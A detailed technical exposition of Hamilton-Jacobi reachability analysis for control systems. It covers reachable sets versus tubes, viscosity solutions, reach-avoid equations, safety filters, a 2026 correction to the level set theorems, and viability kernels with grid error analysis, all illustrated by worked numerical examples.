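Authors use these names loosely. The 2005 paper by Mitchell and colleagues has "reachable sets" in its title but computes the tube. Bansal and colleagues introduce the backward reachable set as the states whose trajectories can reach the target, without mentioning a time, and only later restrict it to the end of the horizon. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) describes its tube as the states from which a trajectory "reaches and remains in the target set", but its formula only requires the trajectory to be in the target set at some time. Fisac and colleagues note that "backwards reachable set" is also a common name for the reach-avoid set.

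The formula distinguishes a set from a tube more reliably than the name does. If it contains "there is a time s in the interval", it defines a tube, and if the time is fixed at the end, it defines a set. The differential equation for a tube also needs an extra condition to account for earlier times. When a paper gives only plots, one can compare them across horizons. A tube never shrinks as the horizon grows, so a region that loses states must be a set.

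Readers also need to check whether the control or the disturbance is trying to reach the target. A "target" can be a goal or a danger, and *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses "backward reachable tube" for both, with the roles of control and disturbance reversed. "Minimal" and "maximal" also have no fixed meaning when there are two inputs. Wetzlinger and Althoff found that authors use similar names for sets with different orders of "for every" and "there is", so they included the quantifiers in the names of their own sets.

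### When backward calculation becomes unstable

Determining whether a safe control exists requires the minimal backward tube, but numerical errors can make that tube very hard to compute. Mitchell warns of this problem in strongly contracting systems, where paths from nearby starts rapidly converge. If the distance between paths shrinks by a factor of e³, about 20, every second, two paths that start a metre apart are only 2.5 millimetres apart after two seconds. Early errors in a forward calculation shrink in the same way. A backward calculation follows the paths in reverse, so a 2.5-millimetre error at the edge of the failure set grows to a metre at the edge of the backward set two seconds earlier.

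The rate at which nearby trajectories converge or separate depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the system's dynamics with respect to its state. If one of the Jacobian's eigenvalues has a real part of −k, differences between trajectories in the corresponding direction shrink roughly as e^(−kt) forward in time and grow roughly as e^(kt) backward.

Mitchell's example is a toggle circuit, whose output has twice the period of its input, so a chain of them can count. Forward analysis had already verified that the circuit works. On the circuit's very short time scale, the strongest contraction rate is on the order of 1,000, and Mitchell concludes that errors in a backward calculation could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more. That number has more than 400 digits, while ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16. The estimate is a prediction based on the eigenvalues along one simulated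 path, not an observed failure.

Sudden jumps can have the same effect. If a jump brings different states close together, reversing it spreads them apart. An impact can bring states together in this way in the rocking block, an example Mitchell used in a 2007 talk.

If a system's motion is reversible in time, a forward algorithm can compute the backward tube by running on the reversed motion, but this doesn't avoid the problem. Paths in the reversed system separate at the same rate, so the difficulty comes from the tube, whichever algorithm computes it.

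Air3D, the game of two aircraft, doesn't have this problem. For a fixed turn rate u, the eigenvalues of its Jacobian are 0 and ±iu. Their real parts are all zero, so small errors don't grow exponentially forward or backward in time. An accurate solution of Air3D is therefore little evidence that a method can handle strong contraction.

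## The Hamilton-Jacobi equation and the proof that it yields the tube

A state is either in the tube or outside it. Bansal and colleagues call a contest with a yes-or-no outcome like this a game of kind, and a contest over a number a game of degree. The value function V replaces the first with the second, which lets us use calculus because V changes gradually from state to state.

### From a short time step to an equation

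The backward reachable set is the simpler case, because only the value of g at the final moment counts. Suppose that time τ remains and the system runs for a short step h with constant inputs u and d. It arrives at about x + h f(x, u, d), with τ − h left. If both players continue as well as possible from there, then

V(τ, x) ≈ max over u, min over d of V(τ − h, x + h f(x, u, d))

Where V is smooth, the value on the right is about V(τ, x) − h ∂V/∂τ + h p · f(x, u, d), where p is the gradient of V with respect to the state. Only the last term depends on the inputs. Cancel V(τ, x) on both sides, divide by h and let h shrink to zero, and the result is the equation for the set:

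∂V/∂τ = H(x, p), where H(x, p) = max over u, min over d of p · f(x, u, d)

The starting condition is V(0, x) = g(x). The product p · f is the rate at which V changes along the motion, and the Hamiltonian H is that rate when both players choose optimally. Each player now chooses a single input value at each state instead of an entire input signal, which is a much easier problem. The equation is called the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation when there are two players and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation when there is only a control. Richard Bellman developed this step-by-step reasoning.

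For the tube, the present moment counts too, so V cannot exceed g:

V(τ, x) ≈ min{ g(x), max over u, min over d of V(τ − h, x + h f(x, u, d)) }

Subtracting V(τ, x) from both sides leaves 0 = min{ g − V, h (H − ∂V/∂τ) }. Neither term can be negative, and at least one must be zero. The factor h makes no difference to that, so after a change of sign the condition reads

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H, V − g } = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x)

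This is a variational inequality. V equals g where the worst moment is now. Where V is below g, the worst moment is still ahead, and V satisfies the same equation as for the backward reachable set.

If the failure set and the dynamics don't change over time, a shorter equation has the same solution:

∂V/∂τ = min(0, H)

More time cannot raise the smallest value of g along a path, so V never increases as τ grows. Both forms of the equation lower V at the rate H where H is negative and leave V at g where H is positive. If the failure set moves, only the variational inequality works.

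### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose a point moves on a line with ẋ = u + d, where the control satisfies |u| ≤ 1 and the disturbance satisfies |d| ≤ D. The failure function is g = |x| − 1, so failure means being within 1 of the origin. The control adds |p| to the Hamiltonian and the disturbance subtracts D|p|, so H = (1 − D)|p|.

With D = 2, the disturbance is stronger and can push the point toward the origin at a net speed of 1, then hold it there. Now H = −|p| and the solution is V = max(|x| − τ, 0) − 1. Both the set and the tube are |x| ≤ 1 + τ, so after three seconds the tube extends to |x| = 4.

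With D = 0.5, the control is stronger and H = 0.5|p|. The equation for the set gives V = |x| + τ/2 − 1, so the set is |x| ≤ 1 − τ/2. It shrinks to a single point at τ = 2 and is empty after that. A point that starts at 0.8, for example, can be at 1.3 or beyond one second later, but the tube includes it because it started in the failure set. Since min(0, H) is zero, V stays equal to g and the tube is |x| ≤ 1 for every horizon.

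### Kinks and viscosity solutions

The derivation assumed that V has a gradient. Mitchell and colleagues note that V can develop kinks, where the gradient jumps, even when g and f are smooth. Kinks typically occur where two plans are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

Requiring the equation to hold only where V has a gradient would allow false solutions. In the example with D = 2, one false solution is W = |x| − τ − 1. It equals g at τ = 0, and away from x = 0 it satisfies ∂W/∂τ = −|p|, since both sides are −1. But after three seconds W is −4 at the origin, while g is never less than −1.

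The accepted definition of a solution is the viscosity solution, which handles kinks in V through conditions on smooth functions that touch V there. A smooth function φ that touches V from above at a point must satisfy ∂φ/∂τ ≤ H(x, ∇φ) there, and one that touches V from below must satisfy ∂φ/∂τ ≥ H(x, ∇φ). For the tube, min(0, H) replaces H. Where V is smooth, the two conditions together are equivalent to the equation. A continuous function that starts at or below g and satisfies the first condition is a subsolution, which bounds V from below.

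The false solution W fails the test from below. The function φ = −τ − 1 touches W from below along x = 0. Its time derivative is −1 and its gradient is zero, so H is zero and the test requires −1 ≥ 0, which is false. The true solution passes everywhere, including at its kinks at |x| = τ. Under the usual conditions on g and f, exactly one viscosity solution exists. Mitchell and colleagues add that it is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its steepness is bounded, so V can have kinks but no jumps.

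### Who sees whose move

In H, the minimum over d is inside the maximum over u, so d is chosen after u and can depend on it. For entire signals, the corresponding assumption is that the disturbance uses a non-anticipative strategy. Such a strategy assigns a disturbance signal to every control signal, and if two control signals agree up to some time, the disturbance signals assigned to them must also agree up to that time. The disturbance can therefore depend on the present control but not on later ones.

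Mitchell and colleagues compare non-anticipative strategies with three alternatives. If both players had to fix their signals in advance, the analysis wouldn't fit controllers that react to the state. If the disturbance knew all future controls, the analysis would be too pessimistic. State feedback, in which both players see only the current state, would fit real controllers best, but it is harder to turn into a differential equation. A non-anticipative strategy gives the disturbance the information it would have under state feedback, plus the current control. This extra information can only lower V, so the computed tube can be too large but not too small.

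Moving second can decide the outcome. Suppose ẋ = ud, where each input must be −1 or +1. The player who moves second chooses which way the point goes, so H is −|p| if the disturbance moves second and would be +|p| if the control did. But the order makes no difference to H when f is the sum of a part without inputs, a part with only the control and a part with only the disturbance. Air3D and the example ẋ = u + d both have this form. CMU Intent Lab, a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that for such systems the best control is the same as under state feedback.

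A more common source of pessimism is that d may change at any instant. If an engineer is unsure of a vehicle's mass and treats it as a disturbance, the analysis protects against a mass that jumps between values during the manoeuvre.

### The freezing input

The step-by-step derivation makes the equation plausible, but a proof must also cover kinks in the value function and arbitrary input signals. When Mitchell and colleagues wrote their 2005 proof, a 1984 theorem by Evans and Souganidis already covered games whose outcome depends only on the final state. That theorem yields the backward reachable set rather than the tube, because the control can escape by driving into the failure set and out the other side before time runs out.

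To close this loophole, they gave the disturbance an extra input w between 0 and 1 that slows the whole system:

ẋ = w f(x, u, d)

With w = 1 the system runs normally, and with w = 0 it stands still. The disturbance can now hold the system in the failure set from the moment it enters until the final time, so failure at any time becomes failure at the end. Slowing the system creates no new failures, because the system passes through the same states, only later, and may not get as far.

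The disturbance now chooses both w and d to minimize w p · f. If the best achievable rate p · f is negative, it chooses w = 1, which gives H. Otherwise it chooses w = 0, which gives zero. The new Hamiltonian is therefore min(0, H).

The remaining step is to show that V ≤ 0 exactly on the tube. If a state is in the tube, the disturbance has a strategy that forces failure at some moment, and it can freeze the system there, so V ≤ 0. If a state is outside the tube, then for every disturbance strategy some control avoids failure, and freezing the system doesn't help the disturbance. This was taken to imply that V > 0, but the implication later turned out to need another condition.

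Earlier formulations had practical defects. One from 2000 applied the minimum with zero only inside the failure set. In the example with D = 0.5, V would then stay at |x| − 1 inside the failure set but rise to |x| − 1 + τ/2 outside. After one second, V would have a jump of 0.5 at |x| = 1, where the calculation has to locate the edge. Another version took the minimum in a separate step after solving the equation. This was faster but unsound for some nonconvex problems, and Mitchell and colleagues restrict it to cases where both the Hamiltonian and the failure set are convex. Taking the minimum over time afterward yields the union of the backward reachable sets, which can leave out unsafe states, as it did for the car at −4.

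A third approach computes the shortest time in which the disturbance can force failure. This function can also jump at the tube's edge, particularly for vehicles that can't stop or hover. Outside the tube it is constant, so it has no slope that a controller could use to stay safe.

### The equation for reach-avoid problems

When the control must reach a target without failing on the way, the problem needs a second function r, which is positive exactly in the target. For each moment s, take the smaller of r at that moment and the lowest value of g up to then. The control wants this number to be positive for some s within the horizon. If V is the best such number the control can guarantee, it satisfies

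min{ g − V, max{ r − V, H − ∂V/∂τ } } = 0, with V(0, x) = min{ g(x), r(x) }

The states with V > 0 form the reach-avoid tube. In each short time step, the equation amounts to changing V at the rate H, raising it to r wherever it is below r, and then lowering it to g wherever it is above g.

Suppose the earlier point with |d| ≤ 0.5 must reach x > 3 without coming within 1 of the origin. The control can guarantee a speed of 0.5 to the right, so for starting points to the right of the failure set, V is the smaller of x − 3 + τ/2 and x − 1. The control can succeed from any x > 2 with two seconds left, and from any x > 1 with four seconds or more. More time adds no starting points, because points farther left would have to cross the failure set.

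In *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, Margellos and Lygeros (2009) proved a version of this result for fixed targets and obstacles by reusing the freezing input, but letting the control choose it. Earlier reach-avoid methods had been hampered by discontinuous Hamiltonians. Fisac and colleagues then allowed the target, the obstacles and the dynamics to change over time. Previously, engineers had to add time to the state as an extra variable, which greatly increases computation when it grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the equation above, r and g can depend on time with almost no extra computation.

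### The safest control

The safest control at a state is the u that attains the maximum in the Hamiltonian:

u*(τ, x) = the u that maximizes min over d of p · f(x, u, d)

For the car in front of a wall, V is s − v²/(2a) when the horizon is long enough for the car to stop. If the brakes deliver a deceleration b between 0 and a, V changes at the rate −v + vb/a. At 10 m/s with a = 5 m/s², this rate is −10 + 2b. Coasting reduces the margin V by 10 metres per second, half braking reduces it by 5, and full braking leaves it unchanged. Full braking is therefore the safest control, and H is zero, so the tube no longer grows with the horizon.

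In Air3D, the rate of change of V contains the turn rate u of the first aircraft multiplied by p₁yᵣ − p₂xᵣ − p₃, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the slopes of V in xᵣ, yᵣ and φᵣ. The first aircraft should turn as sharply as it can, to the left if this number is positive and to the right if it is negative. The turn rate d of the other aircraft is multiplied by p₃ alone, so its most dangerous turn is to the left when p₃ is negative and to the right when p₃ is positive. CMU Intent Lab works through a five-dimensional version in which both vehicles can also change speed. There the control minimizes and the disturbance maximizes, so the turns are reversed. When one of these numbers is zero, its sign doesn't determine the turn, which allows the straight stretches that Merz found.

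There is no gradient at a kink, so Wang and colleagues recommend using a generalized gradient there, such as the slope on one side. In the one-dimensional example, moving left and moving right are equally good ways to escape from the origin.

### How a safety filter uses it

The simplest safety filter switches from the ordinary controller to the safest control, u*, when V reaches zero. People call it least restrictive because it intervenes only when it must. It usually uses the converged V, which no longer changes with the horizon. In continuous time, the safety guarantee follows directly because u* keeps V from falling below zero. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the filter to systems that jump between modes. If a planned jump would lead to an unsafe state, the filter replaces it with a safe jump.

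With abrupt switching, the commands flip back and forth and the motion becomes erratic if the ordinary controller keeps steering toward the edge. Wang and colleagues contrast this with filters based on control barrier functions, which tighten the limit on how fast the margin may shrink as the margin gets smaller. Such a filter picks the permitted control closest to the ordinary controller's command, so it intervenes earlier and more smoothly.

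A more serious problem is that real controllers update only at intervals. Suppose the car above has a margin of half a metre and coasts at 10 m/s until the next update a tenth of a second later. By then it has travelled one metre, V is −0.5, and even full braking is too late.

*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) measured this effect in simulation. A robot moved at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles under a controller that ignored them, so its safety depended on the filter. With updates every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, the standard filter kept the robot safe in 5 to 11 of 100 runs. Borquez then added to the tube every state from which the robot could enter it within one update interval if control and disturbance both worked toward failure. This requires solving the tube equation once more, with V in place of g and a minimum over both inputs. With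 the enlarged tube, the filter kept the robot safe in 67 to 86 of 100 runs.

A correct tube does not by itself make a digital controller safe. The enlarged tube makes the filter switch in time, but V is still computed as if the safest control could change continuously, while the robot holds each command for a whole interval. This mismatch plausibly explains the remaining failures. The grid may also have contributed, since its spacing was 2 centimetres and the standard filter's failures at the shortest interval had a median depth of only 1.6 centimetres.

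### The 2026 correction

The level set theorem states that the tube consists exactly of the states with V ≤ 0. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) showed that the 2005 version lacks a condition. For each state and control, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, meaning that if it can produce two velocities, it can also produce every velocity on the line segment between them.

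Their counterexample has two state variables:

ẋ₁ = u + d, ẋ₂ = 1

The control can take any value from −1 to 1, but the disturbance must be exactly −1 or +1. The failure set is a single point, the origin. Suppose time τ remains and the system starts at x₁ = 0, x₂ = −τ. It reaches x₂ = 0 only at the final moment, so it fails only if x₁ is also zero then.

The Hamiltonian is H = p₂, because the control and the disturbance cancel. The solution of the tube equation is zero at this starting state, so according to the 2005 theorem the disturbance can force failure. But the control can always escape. It plays u = 0 at first. The disturbance can't choose zero in response, so at some moment the integral of d must be nonzero. If the integral is positive, the control plays +1 from then on. Because the disturbance's strategy is non-anticipative, this switch can't alter what the disturbance has already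 done. After the switch, u + d is never negative, so x₁ stays positive and the system misses the origin. If the integral is negative, the control switches to −1 instead.

V is nevertheless zero because the disturbance can come arbitrarily close to success. If it pushes toward x₁ = 0 and updates its direction after every interval of length ε, x₁ never gets farther than 2ε from zero. A shorter interval keeps x₁ closer to zero, but no strategy achieves exactly zero. The 2005 proof has a gap here because V is the greatest lower bound of the margins that the disturbance's strategies leave the control. Outside the tube, every such margin is positive, but their greatest lower bound can still be zero.

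If the disturbance can take every value from −1 to 1, setting d = −u brings the state exactly to the origin, and the theorem gives the right answer. In general, convexity ensures that the disturbance can produce the limiting motion of ever-faster switching, so a best strategy exists, as the corrected proof requires.

The other condition is that a target for the control to reach must be open, meaning that it doesn't include its boundary, while failure sets must be closed. Hirsch and colleagues demonstrate this with the same dynamics, but with both inputs ranging from −1 to 1 and the origin as a target. V is again zero, and the 2014 theorem by Fisac and colleagues counts the start as a success for the control. But the disturbance can watch the control for an instant and then push at full strength in the same direction. The control could have cancelled this push only by pushing fully the other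 way from the beginning, so it can no longer return to x₁ = 0.

Neither error affects the equations or their solutions, only the interpretation of states where V is exactly zero. If V is positive, the control can still guarantee success, and if V is negative, the disturbance can still prevent it. A grid calculation can't distinguish an exact zero from a tiny positive or negative number. In the avoidance example, the mistake is cautious because it labels a safe state unsafe. With a closed target, the mistake is dangerous, but an engineer can avoid it by requiring V > 0.

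Many models meet the convexity condition, which holds whenever the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly and its permitted values form a convex set. Examples are wind up to a certain speed and the turn rate of the other aircraft in Air3D. A model in which a component is either fully on or fully off could violate the condition. Hirsch and colleagues write that the issue should not immediately concern practitioners.

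### One equation for several tasks

The equations in this field grew up separately, under different technical assumptions. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, derive all of them from a single task. The control succeeds if it reaches a target in time or if it is in a given final set when time runs out, provided that it avoids failure until then. Let ℓ be a function that is positive exactly in the final set. The familiar tasks result from leaving out some of the three functions g, r and ℓ:

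| Task of the control | Equation | V(0, x) |
|---|---|---|
| Be in the final set at the end | ∂V/∂τ = H | ℓ |
| Reach the target in time | max{ r − V, H − ∂V/∂τ } = 0 | r |
| Avoid failure throughout | min{ g − V, H − ∂V/∂τ } = 0 | g |
| Be in the final set at the end and avoid failure until then | min{ g − V, H − ∂V/∂τ } = 0 | min{ g, ℓ } |
| Reach the target in time and avoid failure until then | min{ g − V, max{ r − V, H − ∂V/∂τ } } = 0 | min{ g, r } |
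| Combined task | min{ g − V, max{ r − V, H − ∂V/∂τ } } = 0 | min{ g, max{ r, ℓ } } |

The third row is the tube equation with its signs reversed. If ℓ = g, the first row gives the backward reachable set, where the control only has to ensure that the state is outside the failure set at the final time.

Solving the two halves of the combined task separately and taking the larger value at each state can give the wrong answer. Suppose a point moves on a line with ẋ = u + d, where the control u is between 0 and 1 and the disturbance d is between −1 and 1, and it starts at −2 with four seconds left. The target is the interval from −1 to 1, and the final set is everything below 1. The disturbance can keep the point out of the target by pushing left, or out of the final set by pushing right, so the control can't guarantee either half alone. But a point that ends at 1 or beyond must have crossed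 the target on the way, so the disturbance can't prevent both, and the control always succeeds at the combined task.

Engineers can also use the final set to chain tasks. They can solve a later task first and use its value function as ℓ for the earlier one. This method handles requirements tied to particular times and systems whose dynamics change at a known moment.

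## Viability and discriminating kernels: the same theory in terms of sets

Viability theory describes the states outside the tube and needs no value function. It starts from a constraint set K, which contains the states the system may occupy. In a safety problem, K is everything outside the failure set. The viability kernel of K is the part of K from which some control can keep the system in K forever. Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced the kernel in 1985, and Aubin and Frankowska (1995), in *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions*, write that economic and biological applications motivated the idea.

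Suppose a point moves on a line with ẋ = x + u, where |u| ≤ 1, and must stay in K = [−3, 3]. The farther the point is from the origin, the faster it drifts away. At x = 1, full control toward the origin cancels the drift, so the point can stay there. At x = 1.1, the drift is stronger than any control, and the point will eventually leave K. The viability kernel of K is therefore [−1, 1].

### Testing a set by its tangent directions

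A closed set A is a viability domain if, from each of its points, some control keeps the system in A forever. One can check this without following trajectories, by testing whether at every point of A some control produces a velocity tangent to A, meaning one that leads into the set or along its edge. Formally, a velocity v is tangent to A at x if the distance from x + hv to A, divided by h, comes arbitrarily close to zero for small steps h. The test is valid if the velocities available at each state form a convex set and vary continuously with the state.

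Every direction is tangent at interior points of the set, so we only need to check the boundary. For the interval [−r, r], the velocity at the right end is r + u, and some control must make it zero or negative, which is possible when r ≤ 1. The viability kernel is the largest closed viability domain in K, which is again [−1, 1].

The test has a close counterpart in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Where the set's boundary is a level set of V, the gradient p points into the set, and a tangent velocity exists exactly when some control makes p · f ≥ 0. With no disturbance, this condition is H ≥ 0.

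Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre extended the test to games in *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target* (1994). The attacker, Ursule, tries to bring the state into an open target, and the defender, Victor, tries to keep it out forever. A closed set passes the test if, for every input Ursule might choose, Victor has a response that makes the velocity tangent to the set. The discriminating kernel is the largest closed subset of K that passes. If a disturbance with |d| ≤ 0.5 is added to the example, so that ẋ = x + u + d, the control can cancel the drift only up to 0.5, and the kernel shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5].

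They also turned the test into an algorithm. If even the best response at an edge point leaves an outward speed a, then no state within a/(M + ℓ) of that point belongs to the kernel, where M is the system's top speed and ℓ limits how fast the velocity changes from state to state. Without the disturbance, the point at x = 3 moves outward at a speed of at least 2, with M = 4 and ℓ = 1, so the algorithm removes every state within 0.4 of it. Repeating this step shrinks the half-width from 3 to 2.6, then to 2.28, and it converges to 1. Unlike Merz's construction, this algorithm needs no optimal paths.

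### Saint-Pierre's algorithm on a doubling example

The standard algorithm, which Patrick Saint-Pierre published in 1994, works in discrete time. If the point keeps its initial velocity x + u for one second, it moves from x to

x⁺ = 2x + u

so its position doubles at every step, apart from the control's correction of at most 1. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with K₀ = K.
2. Keep each state in Kₙ from which some control leads to a state in Kₙ. The states kept form Kₙ₊₁.
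3. Repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose Kₙ is the interval [−r, r]. The best control brings the next state to a distance of max(0, 2|x| − 1) from the origin. The algorithm therefore keeps x if 2|x| − 1 ≤ r, and the new half-width is (r + 1)/2. With a disturbance of at most 0.5, the condition becomes 2|x| + 0.5 − 1 ≤ r, and the new half-width is (r + 0.5)/2.

| Round | Half-width, control only | Half-width with disturbance |
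|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.8125 |
| 4 | 1.125 | 0.65625 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 |

After n rounds, Kₙ contains exactly the states from which the control can keep the system in K for n steps. Its complement is the tube for a horizon of n steps. Since Kₙ shrinks toward the kernel from outside, stopping early leaves unsafe states in it. For example, the control can keep a system that starts at 1.01 in K for seven steps, but not for eight.

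The column with the disturbance assumes that u is chosen in response to d. Liniger and Lygeros (2017) note in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* that this assumption is part of the definition of a discriminating kernel. If u must be chosen before d is known, the corresponding set is the leadership kernel. Aubin's chapter *Differential Games* draws the same distinction between responding to the opponent's strategy and choosing one's own first.

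For K = [−3, 3], both kernels are [−0.5, 0.5], because the control u = −2x leaves only the disturbance, which is at most 0.5 in magnitude. The kernels differ for K = [−0.4, 0.4]. If the control is chosen with knowledge of d, it can always bring the next state within 0.3 of the origin, so the discriminating kernel is all of K. If the control is chosen first, the disturbance can put the next state anywhere in an interval of length 1, which does not fit inside K, whose length is 0.8, so the leadership kernel is empty. In continuous time the order would not matter for a sum like x + u + d, but here it does because the disturbance acts for a whole step before the control can respond. A digital controller that cannot measure the disturbance in advance needs the leadership kernel.

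### How kernels and tubes correspond

Without a disturbance, a state of K is outside the viability kernel if every control takes the system out of K at some time. This is also the condition for the state to be in the infinite-horizon tube whose failure set is the complement of K, so the kernel is the complement of that tube.

Viability theory, however, requires a closed K, which makes the failure set open, while the level set theorem requires a closed failure set. Often this changes only whether boundary states count as safe. If the point with ẋ = x + u fails as soon as |x| = 1, the safe states are those with |x| < 1. The intervals [−0.9, 0.9], [−0.99, 0.99] and so on are all viability domains, but there is no largest closed one, so the kernel does not exist.

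In other cases the choice can change the status of a whole region. Suppose a point moves right at speed 1, and the control can steer it up or down until it reaches x = 1. After that there is no control, and any nonzero height grows exponentially in size until it reaches 1, which counts as failure. The point stays safe forever only if it passes exactly through (1, 0). If (1, 0) also counts as failure, no start is safe forever. The control can still steer the point past (1, 0) at a height small enough to delay failure beyond any finite time, so a start from which the point can reach (1, 0) may be outside the tube for every finite horizon. If (1, 0) doesn't count as failure, every such start is in the kernel.

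With two players, the set that the responding player tries to stay in or reach must be closed. Cardaliaguet and colleagues let the defender respond, so K is closed. In the game that Hirsch and colleagues corrected, the disturbance responds, so the failure set is closed. Both results also require the convexity condition for the responding player, so that a player who can come arbitrarily close to success can succeed.

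Apart from such questions about the edge, the discriminating kernel therefore matches the complement of the infinite-horizon tube only if the order of moves makes no difference, as in Air3D. Otherwise, the complement corresponds to the leadership kernel, because the control also chooses first in the equation's Hamiltonian.

### Recovering a value function from a kernel

The kernel of a larger system can contain a whole value function, although a kernel by itself only separates safe states from unsafe ones. Aubin and Frankowska proved this for problems in which the control minimizes a running cost, discounted over an infinite horizon. Their construction amounts to adding a variable w to the state. Its rate of change is the discount rate times w, minus the running cost, and it must never become negative. The kernel of this enlarged system consists of the starting pairs (x, w) from which some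 control satisfies this constraint forever. The smallest such w at each x is the value function.

The same idea works for the safety margin. We add a constant c to the state and require g(x) ≥ c at all times. V(x) is then the largest c for which (x, c) is in the kernel. For the braking car at 14 metres and 10 m/s, (x, c) is in the kernel for every c up to 4, so V is 4, as before.

For the drifting point with g = 3 − |x|, this gives V = 3 − |x| when |x| ≤ 1. When |x| > 1, no c works because the point goes to infinity, so the infinite-horizon value drops from 2 to minus infinity at |x| = 1. For a finite horizon T, V is continuous, but just outside |x| = 1 it falls with a slope of e^T, which is about 148 for a horizon of five seconds.

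A kernel algorithm never uses slopes, so it can handle jumps in the value function. *Anytime computation algorithms for approach-evasion differential games* (2013) names this as the main advantage over methods that solve the differential equation, which need the value function to be continuous. However, the kernel algorithm needs an extra state variable on the grid.

### Which way a grid errs

A computer represents K by a finite number of grid points, and the next state rarely falls exactly on one of them. The algorithm therefore accepts a control if the next state is within half a cell of a grid point that is still in the set. In the doubling example with points 0.4 apart, this tolerance of 0.2 acts like extra control. As the algorithm removes points, the outermost one left goes from 2.8 to 2.0, then 1.6, then 1.2, where it stays. But even the best control takes the real system from 1.2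 to 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and then 4.2, which is outside K.

*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) explains that the algorithm approximates the kernel from outside, so its result generally includes points that are not viable. These points are false-safe states, so the error is in the wrong direction for safety. An outer approximation can still show that a state is unsafe.

The algorithm can also discard viable states, because the grid point within half a cell of a viable state may not be viable itself. To prevent this, Cardaliaguet and colleagues enlarge the tolerance by how far apart two neighbouring states can be after one step. In the example, two states 0.2 apart end up 0.4 apart, so the tolerance grows to 0.6 and the algorithm stops at 1.6 instead of 1.2. Their convergence proof for continuous time also requires the grid spacing to shrink with the square of the time step. Halving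 the time step in three dimensions therefore requires 64 times as many grid points. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a kernel computed on a finite grid may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation.

To err on the safe side, Liniger and Lygeros treat the grid error as a disturbance and compute the discriminating kernel. If two states in a cell can end up 0.4 apart, the disturbance is at most 0.4, and the kernel in the example shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−0.6, 0.6]. Every state within half a cell of this smaller interval, meaning every state in [−0.8, 0.8], has a control that leads back into the smaller interval. With half the grid spacing, the kernel grows to [−0.8, 0.8].

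They tested the method on miniature race cars on a track 37 centimetres wide. Every 0.16 seconds a planner chose among 129 constant-velocity motions, and it considered only plans that stayed in the kernel. On a grid of 157 million points, the ordinary kernel took 12 hours to compute and the discriminating kernel took 4.6 days. In simulations of about 23 laps, either kernel reduced the median planning time from 44 milliseconds to about 1, and the average lap time from 8.8 to 8.4 seconds. The faster planning is a large practical gain because the controller has to act every 20 milliseconds.

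The evidence for greater safety is weaker. The car was off the permitted track in 10 of 10,000 time steps without a kernel, 3 with the ordinary kernel and 6 with the discriminating kernel. The guarantee covers the planner's simplified model, but the simulated car had tyres that could slip. Liniger and Lygeros nevertheless conclude from all their simulations and experiments that the discriminating kernel makes driving safer but laps slightly slower.

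The errors of other methods also have a known direction. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016) use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of rounded numbers, to enclose the kernel between an inner and an outer approximation. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* presents a method that overestimates the unsafe set at any grid resolution and also computes a value function, which shows by how much a state is safe.

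### Kernels compared with the differential equation

Mitchell called the two approaches theoretically equivalent in his 2007 talk, *Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation*. In practice, kernels apply to a wider range of problems. The theory needs only a set of possible velocities or next states for each state, so it can handle some systems whose velocity jumps by including the possibilities from both sides of the jump. Liniger and Lygeros did this where their planner switches from one motion to another.

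Kernels also build in state constraints, since K can be any closed set. Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1999), in *Set-Valued Numerical Analysis for Optimal Control and Differential Games*, stress that this works even if the control cannot steer the system away from the edge of K. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged both advantages. They also acknowledged that some kernel schemes guarantee the direction of their error, which solvers for the Hamilton-Jacobi equation did not then do. The reach-avoid equation has since made constraints much easier to handle in the Hamilton-Jacobi approach too.

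The equation's advantage is that V is continuous when the horizon is finite, so a solver can interpolate between grid points to find where V crosses zero. A basic kernel algorithm marks each point as in or out, so it locates the edge only to the nearest cell. A safety filter can also use V to measure each safe state's margin and rank its controls, whereas with a kernel it can only check which controls keep the next state inside. Leaving out time doesn't save computation, since, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, the kernel algorithm's repeated rounds take about as much time and memory as the equation's time steps.

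### Linear systems with up to twenty dimensions

Both approaches store a grid, so they suffer from the curse of dimensionality. Algorithms that follow whole sets of trajectories avoid it for some systems, but they compute maximal sets, while avoiding failure requires the minimal tube. Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues (2013), in *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems*, showed how to obtain the minimal tube from maximal sets. The states from which some control leads into Kₙ form a maximal backward reachable set for one step. Intersecting this set with K gives Kₙ₊₁, so an algorithm for maximal sets can compute the kernel one step at a time.

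For a linear system, each step takes only a few simple geometric operations. In the doubling example, one widens the interval by 1 on each side to account for the control, halves it to undo the doubling, and intersects it with [−3, 3]. In continuous time, the system could leave K between two steps and return, so Maidens and colleagues first shrink K by the greatest distance the system can travel in one step. The drifting point has a top speed of 4 in K, so a step of 0.1 seconds removes 0.4 from each end, and a step of one second would remove all of K.

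They compared three ways to store the sets:

- **Polytopes**, which have flat faces, give the exact kernel for a discrete-time linear system with flat constraints. But the number of corners can multiply at every step, and the method became infeasible above four dimensions.
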